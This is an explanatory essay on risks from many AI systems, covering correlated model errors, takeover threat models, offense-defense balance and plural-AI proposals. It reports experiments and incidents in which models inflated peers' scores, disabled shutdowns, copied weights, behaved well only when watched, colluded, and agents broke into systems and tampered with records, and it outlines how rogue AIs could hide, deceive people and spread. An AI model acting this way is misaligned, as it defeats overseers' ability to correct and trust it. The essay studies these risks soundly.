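The most promising protection is to have an aligned system among the rivals. In Veld's sequel, the American government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records and casts doubt on Elara-3, but they are enough for the president to shut Agent-4 down. Deep-2, which is misaligned, persuades Chinese experts to doubt the same results. Supervision by a rival partly works, then, when the rival is aligned. An aligned system benefits from having the truth and human support, but it may have to ask permission before it acts, and it won't harm people to gain an advantage.

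An aligned system can also bargain for people who could not bargain for themselves. This is what separates the two endings of *AI 2027*. Both have two superintelligences, a secret deal and a Consensus-1, but there is only one ending in which either superintelligence aims to keep people alive.

### How the forecasts have fared

The team thought 2027 was roughly the single most likely year for AGI, but never thought superhuman AI was sure to arrive that year. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give median dates for AGI ranging from 2028 to 2035. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that vaguer claims are more likely to be true.

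*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, on quantitative measures, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, AI would advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put this between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

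Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again (FutureSearch, 2026). One milestone they track is when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's dates moved slightly earlier again that summer, according to the AI Futures Project.

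Late 2026 looks closer to the scenario than 2025 did. In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, although the two figures measure different things. The fictional company OpenBrain finds in January 2027 that its model might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, but OpenAI's real agents had already escaped in May 2026.

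The scenario wrongly put one American company three to nine months ahead of the others. The leading companies were almost level in late 2026, which is closer to Veld's sequel, so a real negotiation might involve more than two systems.

The team has also described the outcome it would prefer, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the plan has the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly. In the original story, the two governments fail to reach this agreement in December 2027, and the AIs make one for them seven months later.

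## Many AI systems that share the same flaw

The AIs that take over in *AI 2027* are far more intelligent than any person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could also overpower humanity, because there could be so many of them. He sets aside why they would want to, and asks who would win if, "for some weird reason", people kept building AI systems that worked together to overthrow humanity.

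### How many copies could run

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about AI that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. He assumes that training such an AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. With the computing power that went into training, the developer could then run the AI for

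10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

This is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could find ways to run more copies on each chip and earn money to rent more chips.

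For OpenAI, Chan and colleagues estimated the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The high end is not far below Karnofsky's figure. The low end is roughly the size of the American armed forces. A force that size would be a formidable opponent but could not rival humanity in numbers. If the low figure is right, the AIs would first have to multiply, which they could do only if people kept buying chips for them or failed to notice them getting their own.

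People could also switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find a way around this. They could bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers and land for them, or use a company's machines for their own purposes while appearing to do its work. A protected base would not have to be strong enough to win a war. It might be safe for the same reason many small countries are, which is that attacking it would do the attacker more harm than good.

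Most of the AIs would behave well in the meantime. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the edge of revolution, which avoids hopeless local uprisings and waits for a real chance of success. He expects some warning signs, but people have often gone from peace to civil war very quickly.

Running only a few AIs might not be much safer. Karnofsky compares the situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark, an image from the researcher Carl Shulman. If the world has plenty of computing power and little of it runs AI, a single escaped system could break into some servers, copy itself, earn money and rent more servers, with few other AIs to compete against.

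### Why a balance of power might fail

The idea that companies and governments with their own AIs would keep each other in check assumes that each AI stays on its owner's side. Karnofsky calls the idea a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. But if the AIs all have goals that conflict with ours and are willing to work together, he argues, the outcome depends on how their total number and resources compare with those of people. Even if fifty companies each had their own AI workforce, all the AIs would then be on one side and people on the other.

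Karnofsky's reply is sound if AIs at many different companies are misaligned at the same time and cooperate with one another rather than with people. He assumes both, but they are the two points most in dispute, and either could be true without the other.

### Ten chances or one

The chance that many AI systems all go wrong at the same time depends on how closely their alignment is correlated. Suppose each of ten AGIs has Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's 10% chance of being aligned. If those chances are independent, the probability that none is aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If whatever makes one misaligned makes all of them misaligned, the probability is 90%.

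| | Independent systems | Systems that share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number aligned | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none is aligned | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten are aligned | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Reality would probably lie in between. If three developers built the ten systems, and each developer's systems were either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance that no system was aligned would be 0.9³, or 73%. So the number of separate attempts at alignment matters more than the number of systems.

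People who picture many AGIs usually imagine better odds of alignment than these. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 65% if they fail independently, but only 10% if they all succeed or fail together. So if alignment usually works, someone who worries about a single rogue system should want AIs to be alike. Someone who expects alignment to usually fail should want variety, because it raises the chance that at least one AI is aligned.

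### What would make systems fail together

The cost of training is one reason to expect AIs to be alike. If training a model costs as much as running hundreds of millions of copies for a year, most organisations will rent or adapt somebody else's. A bank, a hospital and a ministry might all start from the same base model, the product of the long, expensive first stage of training, and each add a little training for its own work. A flaw in the base model could then turn up in all three.

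Even developers who can afford to train their own models have a reason to copy one another's methods. A failed training run wastes a great deal of money, so it is safer to repeat what worked for the leader. But a method is judged to have worked if the model is useful and seems well behaved, so rivals might unknowingly copy a method that produced a model that only pretended to share its makers' aims.

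Developers also train models on text that other models have written, and this can pass on traits in unexpected ways. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

This effect, called "subliminal learning", appeared reliably in several OpenAI models and in some smaller open ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that adjusts only a small set of added numbers. If that is right, hidden traits may spread less easily through other kinds of training, though a model could still learn traits that are plain to see in the text. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not disclose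 how its fine-tuning service works.

AI systems increasingly help build their successors. An aligned system that was good at alignment research could make the next system aligned too, while a misaligned one could pass on its own aims, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. The alignment of the first very capable system might therefore determine whether most later ones are aligned, even if many companies built them.

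### How alike today's models are

Ordinary mistakes are easier to measure than alignment. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

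Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

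Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ of them, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but the example shows that twenty separate decisions give little protection if the decision-makers make similar judgments.

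Forecasts by different companies' models are also strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters make errors of about the same size, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of

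n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.3.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may differ. More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which suggests that newer models are at least as alike, but we should be careful about what we count as similarity. One widely discussed study argued that models have become an "Artificial Hivemind". In its best-known example, 25 models asked for a metaphor about time produced just two main ideas: time as a river and time as a weaver.

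Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put almost the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in only 13.6%, and there were 35 other comparisons, including a sculptor and a pickpocket. They also found the earlier study's similarity threshold too lenient. That study counted two answers as alike if their similarity score was above 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored that high.

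Some of the effect remained after this check, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues could also make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

None of these studies measured goals, and two AIs can make the same mistake in chemistry without having the same goals. Still, if models from rival companies share so many unintended mistakes, we can't assume that one model's alignment is independent of another's.

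### Whether models protect one another

Shared mistakes can weaken supervision even without collusion between AIs. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

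Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, looked for something closer to deliberate protection. They had one model grade another model's work, or manage files on a server that held the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a model). If the first model did its job properly, the other would be shut down or deleted. The researchers never asked the first model to protect the other, but it could learn from a company file or a memory summary how well the two had worked together.

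In one study, all eight models tested, from six developers, sometimes protected another model. They raised its score, disabled its shutdown, moved its weights elsewhere, or followed the rules only when they expected people to be watching. They protected even models that had been uncooperative, though they protected helpful ones more often.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly partner in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro moved a partner's weights in up to 97% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when it had a partner and 1% of the time when it did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. Open refusal is still a failure to follow instructions, but the people in charge would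 know about it.

The models may have been playing a part. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that some critics think the results reflect how Potter and colleagues set up the experiment, and that the models may have recognised a simulation. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also moved weights when it ran in software that companies use for their own agents. This setting was more realistic, but the situation was still invented.

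*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The overall pattern held in most scenarios, but the exact rates sometimes differed. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash themselves and also got different figures, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% is therefore best read as an example of how strong the effect can be.

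The replication also tested whether the models favored other AIs over humans. In one version, a low score would get a human employee fired, and everything else stayed the same. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how far they protected the human and the AI. This is somewhat reassuring, because Karnofsky's scenario depends on AIs siding with one another against people. But a model that falsifies a report to save a colleague, human or AI, is still a bad supervisor.

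The causes are unclear. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to protect other models less, though the pattern was uneven. Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. When Kimi K2.5 did protect another model, its written reasoning almost always included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification. Potter and colleagues suggest several explanations, including role-play, imitation of stories in the training data, and safety training that taught the models to avoid harm too broadly.

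*Colosseum* (2026) gave groups of AI agents a shared task and let some of them form a coalition with its own aims. It measured collusion by how far the agents' choices left the group below the best result it could have achieved by cooperating. When agents had a secret channel, most models showed some tendency to collude without being prompted to. But they often agreed on plans to collude in their messages and then acted honestly, so a monitor who read only the messages would overestimate the harm.

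*The Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI agents that should have worked separately acted together during the July 2026 incident, and that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found none that had tried to warn people.

### Reasons to expect variety

Systems from rival companies will have less in common than agents from one company. The leading developers train their own models, and a government that fears depending on a foreign AI has a reason to fund a domestic one. Even if developers use similar methods, they use different data and make different choices late in training, when they shape how a model behaves.

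Customers then fine-tune models for different work, and people disagree about how much this matters for alignment. Some think fine-tuning a very general model mainly sets its task and leaves its underlying goals unchanged, so a thousand specialised versions would share the same goals. Others think fine-tuning can change a model so much that it is in effect a different one. In Anthropic's experiments, training on ethical advice also changed how Claude behaved elsewhere, which gives the second view some support. Potter and colleagues' results partly support both views. Every model they tested had the same flaw, but the models differed greatly in how often it appeared and what form it took.

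AIs could also each be misaligned in a different way. If training produces goals as arbitrary as those of the imaginary chatbot Mink, two companies could use the same method and end up with systems that have quite different goals. Those systems would have to strike a deal before they could act together, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do. Even identical AIs might not cooperate automatically. People are very similar to one another and still go to war, and two copies that work for rival owners could compete for the same resources.

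Variety would also make an early warning more likely. If ten misaligned systems have different goals and expect different futures, one of them may act too soon, perhaps because its makers are about to replace it. Systems with the same goals have less reason to hurry, because their replacements would probably share those goals. They could still reveal their goals while they were too weak to hide them. If people understood the failure, they would then have a chance to correct the method that all the developers shared.

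The freedom to modify models also means that even if nearly every AI came from one well-aligned model, a few would probably be misaligned. Anyone who downloads an aligned model can train it further, and might ruin its alignment carelessly or deliberately.

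## Mostly aligned AGIs facing one that is out of control

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that good AGIs would be powerful but would still fail in many scenarios to deal with the few bad ones. People who find a world of mostly aligned AGIs reassuring usually expect the good ones to succeed.

### Why good AGIs might fail

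Byrnes thinks attack is often easier than defence, that people would not trust good AGIs enough, and that the defenders would be short of resources. It may also be too late to stop some bad AGIs once they exist, so the defenders would have to prevent anyone from building them.

Aligned AGIs could be slow to stop a rogue one if their owners don't know whether to trust them. Suppose an aligned AGI tells its owners that a rogue system has copied itself onto a hospital's computers, and asks for permission to break in and delete it. The owners can't easily check the story, and a misaligned AGI that wanted access to the computers would tell the same one. While they decide, the rogue keeps spreading. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.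 They had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss their options and recommend a response. Real officials would have to do the same against opponents that think much faster than they do.

Aligned AGIs would also have to obey the law, or their owners would be liable. A rogue AGI can copy itself onto any server it can break into, spend money from hacked accounts and hire people under false pretences. Aligned AGIs would need the consent of the server's owner or the authority of the police to access that server, perhaps in several countries at once. If the rogue gathers power without breaking any law, there may be nobody with the authority to stop it. Acting legally does give aligned AGIs some advantages, since they can work openly with banks, network operators and the army, and people are more likely to believe them.

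AI agents have already stolen and deceived. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He sees three drastic remedies:

- forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI
- defending the world with friendly AGIs that people can't correct or switch off
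- building an enormous defence system against all AGIs after one of them has caused a catastrophe

He expects few people to adopt any of these. It is hard to build an AGI that is both safe and powerful enough, responsible people would hesitate to use one aggressively, and a small mistake could be disastrous. For example, if the friendly AGI's values turned out to be slightly wrong, nobody could change them.

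How desperate the situation is depends on how large the attackers' advantage is, which varies a good deal from field to field.

### Software flaws: attack first, defence later

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines the more useful question of how the balance changes as both sides invest more.

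Their model concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who make and use the software do not. Suppose a system has N flaws. Attackers search hard enough to find A of them, and defenders search hard enough to find D and fix everything they find. If the two sides search independently, the attackers can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

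| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

As both sides search more, attackers gain at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Eventually the defenders find nearly all of them, leaving attackers little to discover. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land warfare. France had not extended the Maginot Line, its border fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, so Germany was able to get around it in 1940. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

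In this model, the share of the searching that aligned AGIs need to do depends on how much searching is done in total. Suppose they do 99% of it, and all the searching together is just enough to find every flaw once. The rogue systems find 1% of the flaws, and the defenders miss 1% of those, so out of 100,000 flaws the rogues have ten they can use. If everyone searches ten times as hard, aligned systems could find every flaw with only a tenth of the total effort, and the rogues would have none to use even if they did the other nine-tenths.

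This assumes that developers add no new flaws in the meantime and that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that automated tools would decisively favour defence only if they let defenders find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. Defenders would also benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, which is plausible because rival companies' models make similar mistakes.

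### Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them

AI has made software flaws much easier to find since Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives early results from defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview. With the model's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

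The results were less encouraging for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects, and the model flagged about 6,200 flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

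A flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still open to attack. If only 14% of known flaws have fixes, as in these figures, attackers could still use 86% of the flaws they find, even if defenders know about all of them. But the 14% comes from early in the project, when many reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Companies repairing their own programs were faster. Customers used a less capable Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

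In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would put them at risk. Withholding details until then is standard practice, but it meant that outsiders had to take much of the report on trust.

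*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority, which suggests that hurried fixes were breaking things. The flaws that AI finds may also be worse than average. An analysis by Google found that they are more likely to let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*).

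It is hard to tell from 100,000 disclosed flaws how far along the curve we are. Defenders know about those flaws, so they may be close to finding them all, or there may be far more left to find. Anthropic expects a dangerous period while people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly, followed by software much safer than today's. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cyber conflict because both are mostly digital, though human organisations might slow the defenders down. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that AI may help attackers more, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. A small hospital can't pay for such a model and a thousand contractors the way a bank can.

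### Why biology is harder to defend

Aligned AGIs could help design a vaccine as quickly as a rogue AGI designed a virus. But Chan and colleagues point out that viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person after another.

Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 people and doubles every week, though a real one would slow as people stayed at home or became immune. If a vaccine takes 20 weeks, two for design and 18 for testing, production and delivery, about 100 million people would catch the disease before the vaccine is ready. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the figure would still be about 26 million. Cutting the whole process to 10 weeks would reduce it to about 100,000. So most of the benefit comes from faster factories and trials, which more AGIs can't provide just by thinking.

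*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises a RAND report that lists further advantages for the attacker. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and emergency staff cost billions. An attacker can fail many times, but defenders may have to stop every attack. An attacker can also choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens or engineer a new variant. The defenders' one advantage is that governments and drug companies have more money, equipment and knowledge than people working in secret. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), researchers at RAND have been exploring how AI agents could erode part of that advantage by reducing the expertise needed to make a biological weapon.

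The number of pathogens also makes it hard for defenders to catch up by spending more. They can do this with software, because a developer can search for every flaw in a program, but nobody can stockpile a vaccine for every possible virus. Defences that work against many pathogens at once, such as disinfecting the air, could change this. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also thinks that biology favours attack but that future technology could conceivably shift the balance.

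The historical record is more comforting. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, and *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* finds no noticeable effect on how often biological attacks happen or how much harm they do. This may be due more to motives than to defences. Few people want to start a pandemic, and those who do could die in it, whereas an AI could not catch the disease.

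### A rogue can choose where to attack

It makes sense to build defences in fields where defence is easier than attack, but *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that an intelligent attacker would then attack in another field. Success in one field might be enough to take over, so defenders have to hold all of them. If there were five ways to take over and defences had an independent 90% chance of holding against each, the chance that all five held would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

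A rogue AGI could attack by starting a nuclear war between other countries. Nuclear weapons may be hard to hack, though. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, notes that the weapons and their launch systems are fairly simple, and that the first ones contained no computers. LawAI was considering whether a country with AGI could disable its rivals' weapons, but the same simplicity would make it harder for a rogue AGI to launch them. The rogue might find it easier to deceive the people in charge, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

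Few good options remain once a rogue AI has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics, and releasing a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue. Each might fail and could do great damage. The first two would also disable many of the aligned AGIs.

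### Greater resources, and the comparison with crime

The best reply to Byrnes is that the defenders would have far more resources. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and able to use any plan it could use. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people would keep 99% of the total. The groups might do even better by joining forces to shut the AI down. Christiano credits the symmetry argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

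This works only if people's aligned AIs are as good as the unaligned one at gaining influence, and if the unaligned AI's plans would work equally well for people. A secret attack breaks this symmetry, because the 99 groups may not know they are in a contest until they have lost it. A pandemic also breaks it, because a system that doesn't need people can use one to get rid of its rivals, but people can't copy that plan without dying themselves.

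Human societies already live with people who steal and kill. If one in a hundred people in a country of ten million is a criminal, the country has 100,000 criminals, but life goes on normally for most people. This is partly because criminals are no more capable than the police and usually need help from others, who may inform on them. Much of this would also apply to a rogue AGI at about human level, which would need servers and money and would face many investigators as capable as itself.

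But societies can tolerate crime only because each crime does limited harm. The police don't prevent every murder, but they catch enough murderers to deter others and to stop the same person from killing again. This would be no use against a crime that killed everyone. AGIs can also copy themselves, so catching one copy may achieve little. The comparison is therefore reassuring about fraud, theft and most hacking by rogue AGIs, but much less so about engineered pandemics.

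*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* makes the hopeful case with longer-run data. The share of people who die in conflicts has risen and fallen over the centuries, but no new technology has moved it far outside its range between 1400 and 1650. This is some evidence against expecting AI to be different. But deaths in war also depend on whether people choose to fight. There is no good defence against a large nuclear attack, and people have been safe from one so far because nobody has ordered it. A misaligned AI also might not want a habitable country after a war, whereas human conquerors usually do.

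### How many aligned systems would be enough

In an open struggle, the required share of aligned systems depends on how much more effective attack is than defence. If each unit of attacking resources can overcome k units of defending resources, the aligned systems win if their share of resources is greater than

k / (1 + k)

Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through at any one point. That would make k one-third, and the aligned systems could win with just over a quarter of the resources.

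The calculation is different if a single success would be fatal. Suppose there are a million AGIs, and each misaligned one makes one attempt with probability q of success. If n AGIs are misaligned and their attempts are independent, the probability that everyone survives is (1 − q)ⁿ. The last two rows of the table show what is needed to keep the total risk at about 1%.

| Assumption | Aligned share needed |
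|---|---|
| Influence stays in proportion to resources | No minimum, and 99% aligned keeps about 99% of influence |
| Open struggle, defence three times as effective | More than 25% |
| Open struggle, both equally effective | More than 50% |
| Open struggle, attack 100 times as effective | More than 99% |
| One success is fatal, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | About 99% |
| One success is fatal, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance | About 99.999% |

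So "mostly aligned" could be more than enough or not nearly enough. The last two rows show how large an effect better defences can have. If they cut each rogue's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a million, 10,000 rogues would pose the same overall risk as ten did under the weaker defences. Alignment researchers would find it very hard to reduce the risk as much by preventing systems from going rogue.

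These shares should count only the resources that go into defence. If 99% of AGIs are aligned but only one in a hundred of those works on security, the defenders are no stronger than the rogues. The other aligned AGIs would be writing software or answering customers' questions, and their owners would have to agree to move them to defence. This is one way good AGIs could run short of resources, as Byrnes fears, while making up nearly the whole population. Reassigning AGIs would also take time, and in the lag-attack-defence model a defender may have very little.

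### When every AGI obeys its owner

A takeover could happen even if no AGI were misaligned. An AGI that follows orders is probably easier to build than one with good values, and it suits the people in charge, who tend to like power. So the first AGIs might all do what their owners say.

The owners of the leading AGI could use it to prevent anyone else from building one, which researchers call a "pivotal act". But they might have to sabotage foreign projects and then monitor the whole world, at the risk of nuclear war, and most people would be too afraid to do this. If they didn't act, AGIs that can improve themselves would spread to more and more owners. Eventually one owner might order an AGI to hide, build factories out of sight, make itself more intelligent and take over. Each owner would know that the others could do this, and that whoever moved first would probably win.

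The danger grows with the number of owners. If each has a 0.1% chance of giving such an order in any year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.9% with nine owners and 63% with a thousand. All their AGIs already count as aligned, so raising the aligned share would not reduce this danger.

Critics say this argument contradicts itself, because if whoever attacks first can defeat everyone else, the first AGI should have been able to carry out the pivotal act. But even if the act is possible, decent owners might keep putting it off because it would be so bloody, which would leave it to someone with fewer scruples. Another objection is that each owner would have superhuman advice, so an AGI that foresaw a disastrous war could warn its owner and suggest a deal with the others. However, an owner who expected to win might ignore the warning.

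Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent. Nine countries have them, and none has used one in war since 1945. A handful of governments with AGIs might similarly deter attacks, at least for a while, by threatening to retaliate together against any attacker. To keep the group small, they would have to stop others from getting AGI, which might require monitoring every large computing cluster in the world.

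## Proposals for a society prepared for many AI systems

Keeping AGI in the hands of a few governments is one way to limit the danger from its owners. In December 2015, OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk proposed the opposite, telling the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Altman compared AI systems with people, most of whom are decent enough to contain the few who aren't.

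OpenAI now keeps the weights of its best models secret, but Altman still dislikes the idea of one dominant system. He argued against a single superintelligence in a late October podcast that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*.

### Giving everyone access

*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the founders' case. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk, so he wants many companies to compete and nearly everyone to have capable AI. He argues that several companies are much safer than one, even if they all keep their weights secret, and that open-weight models make a monopoly even harder to achieve.

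This works only if no company can lock in its lead. Naam argues that AI models lack the network effects that kept people on one operating system, and that customers can switch between models at almost no cost. The near tie between the leading companies in late 2026 supports his argument. But a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead even if every customer were free to leave.

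Defenders also have to benefit more than attackers from wide access, which depends partly on timing. A public release of Claude Mythos Preview would have given both sides access on the same day, without the five-month head start that Anthropic gave trusted defenders. But everyone else had to wait, and a private company chose who got early access, which is the kind of power Naam distrusts.

Naam would also like developers to check their AIs using other developers' models. This requires models that notice and report each other's faults. Such checks are less reliable than they might seem, because today's models share many mistakes and, in experiments, some have falsified reports to protect another model.

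In a July 2026 essay, Naam puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a single controlling AI. He writes that the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He says he would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". But the evidence for that might come too late, since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A dictator with a superintelligence might be just as hard to remove. Either mistake could be permanent, so it isn't obvious that either side should get the benefit of the doubt.

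One reader criticized the July essay by asking people to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Dickens (2026) is a more sympathetic critic. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) observes that the most powerful person today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could change that, and people would then keep their freedoms only if its controllers let them. But Dickens doesn't expect AI to spread evenly by itself, and thinks that spreading it would increase the risk of catastrophe through competition. Dickens would rather pause frontier development and treats wide distribution as a contingency plan.

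### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, shares Naam's fear of concentrated power but puts more weight on what people build before dangerous AI arrives. Fortune (2023) describes his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin is selective about which technologies to speed up, favouring those that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. He calls this approach "d/acc". The "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralisation", among other words, and "acc" stands for "acceleration".

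Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this to the scenario's race ending, in which Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that the leading AI gains nearly godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are, even though people in the same story can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

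He gives rough numbers for diseases that spread through the air. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by half as much again. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

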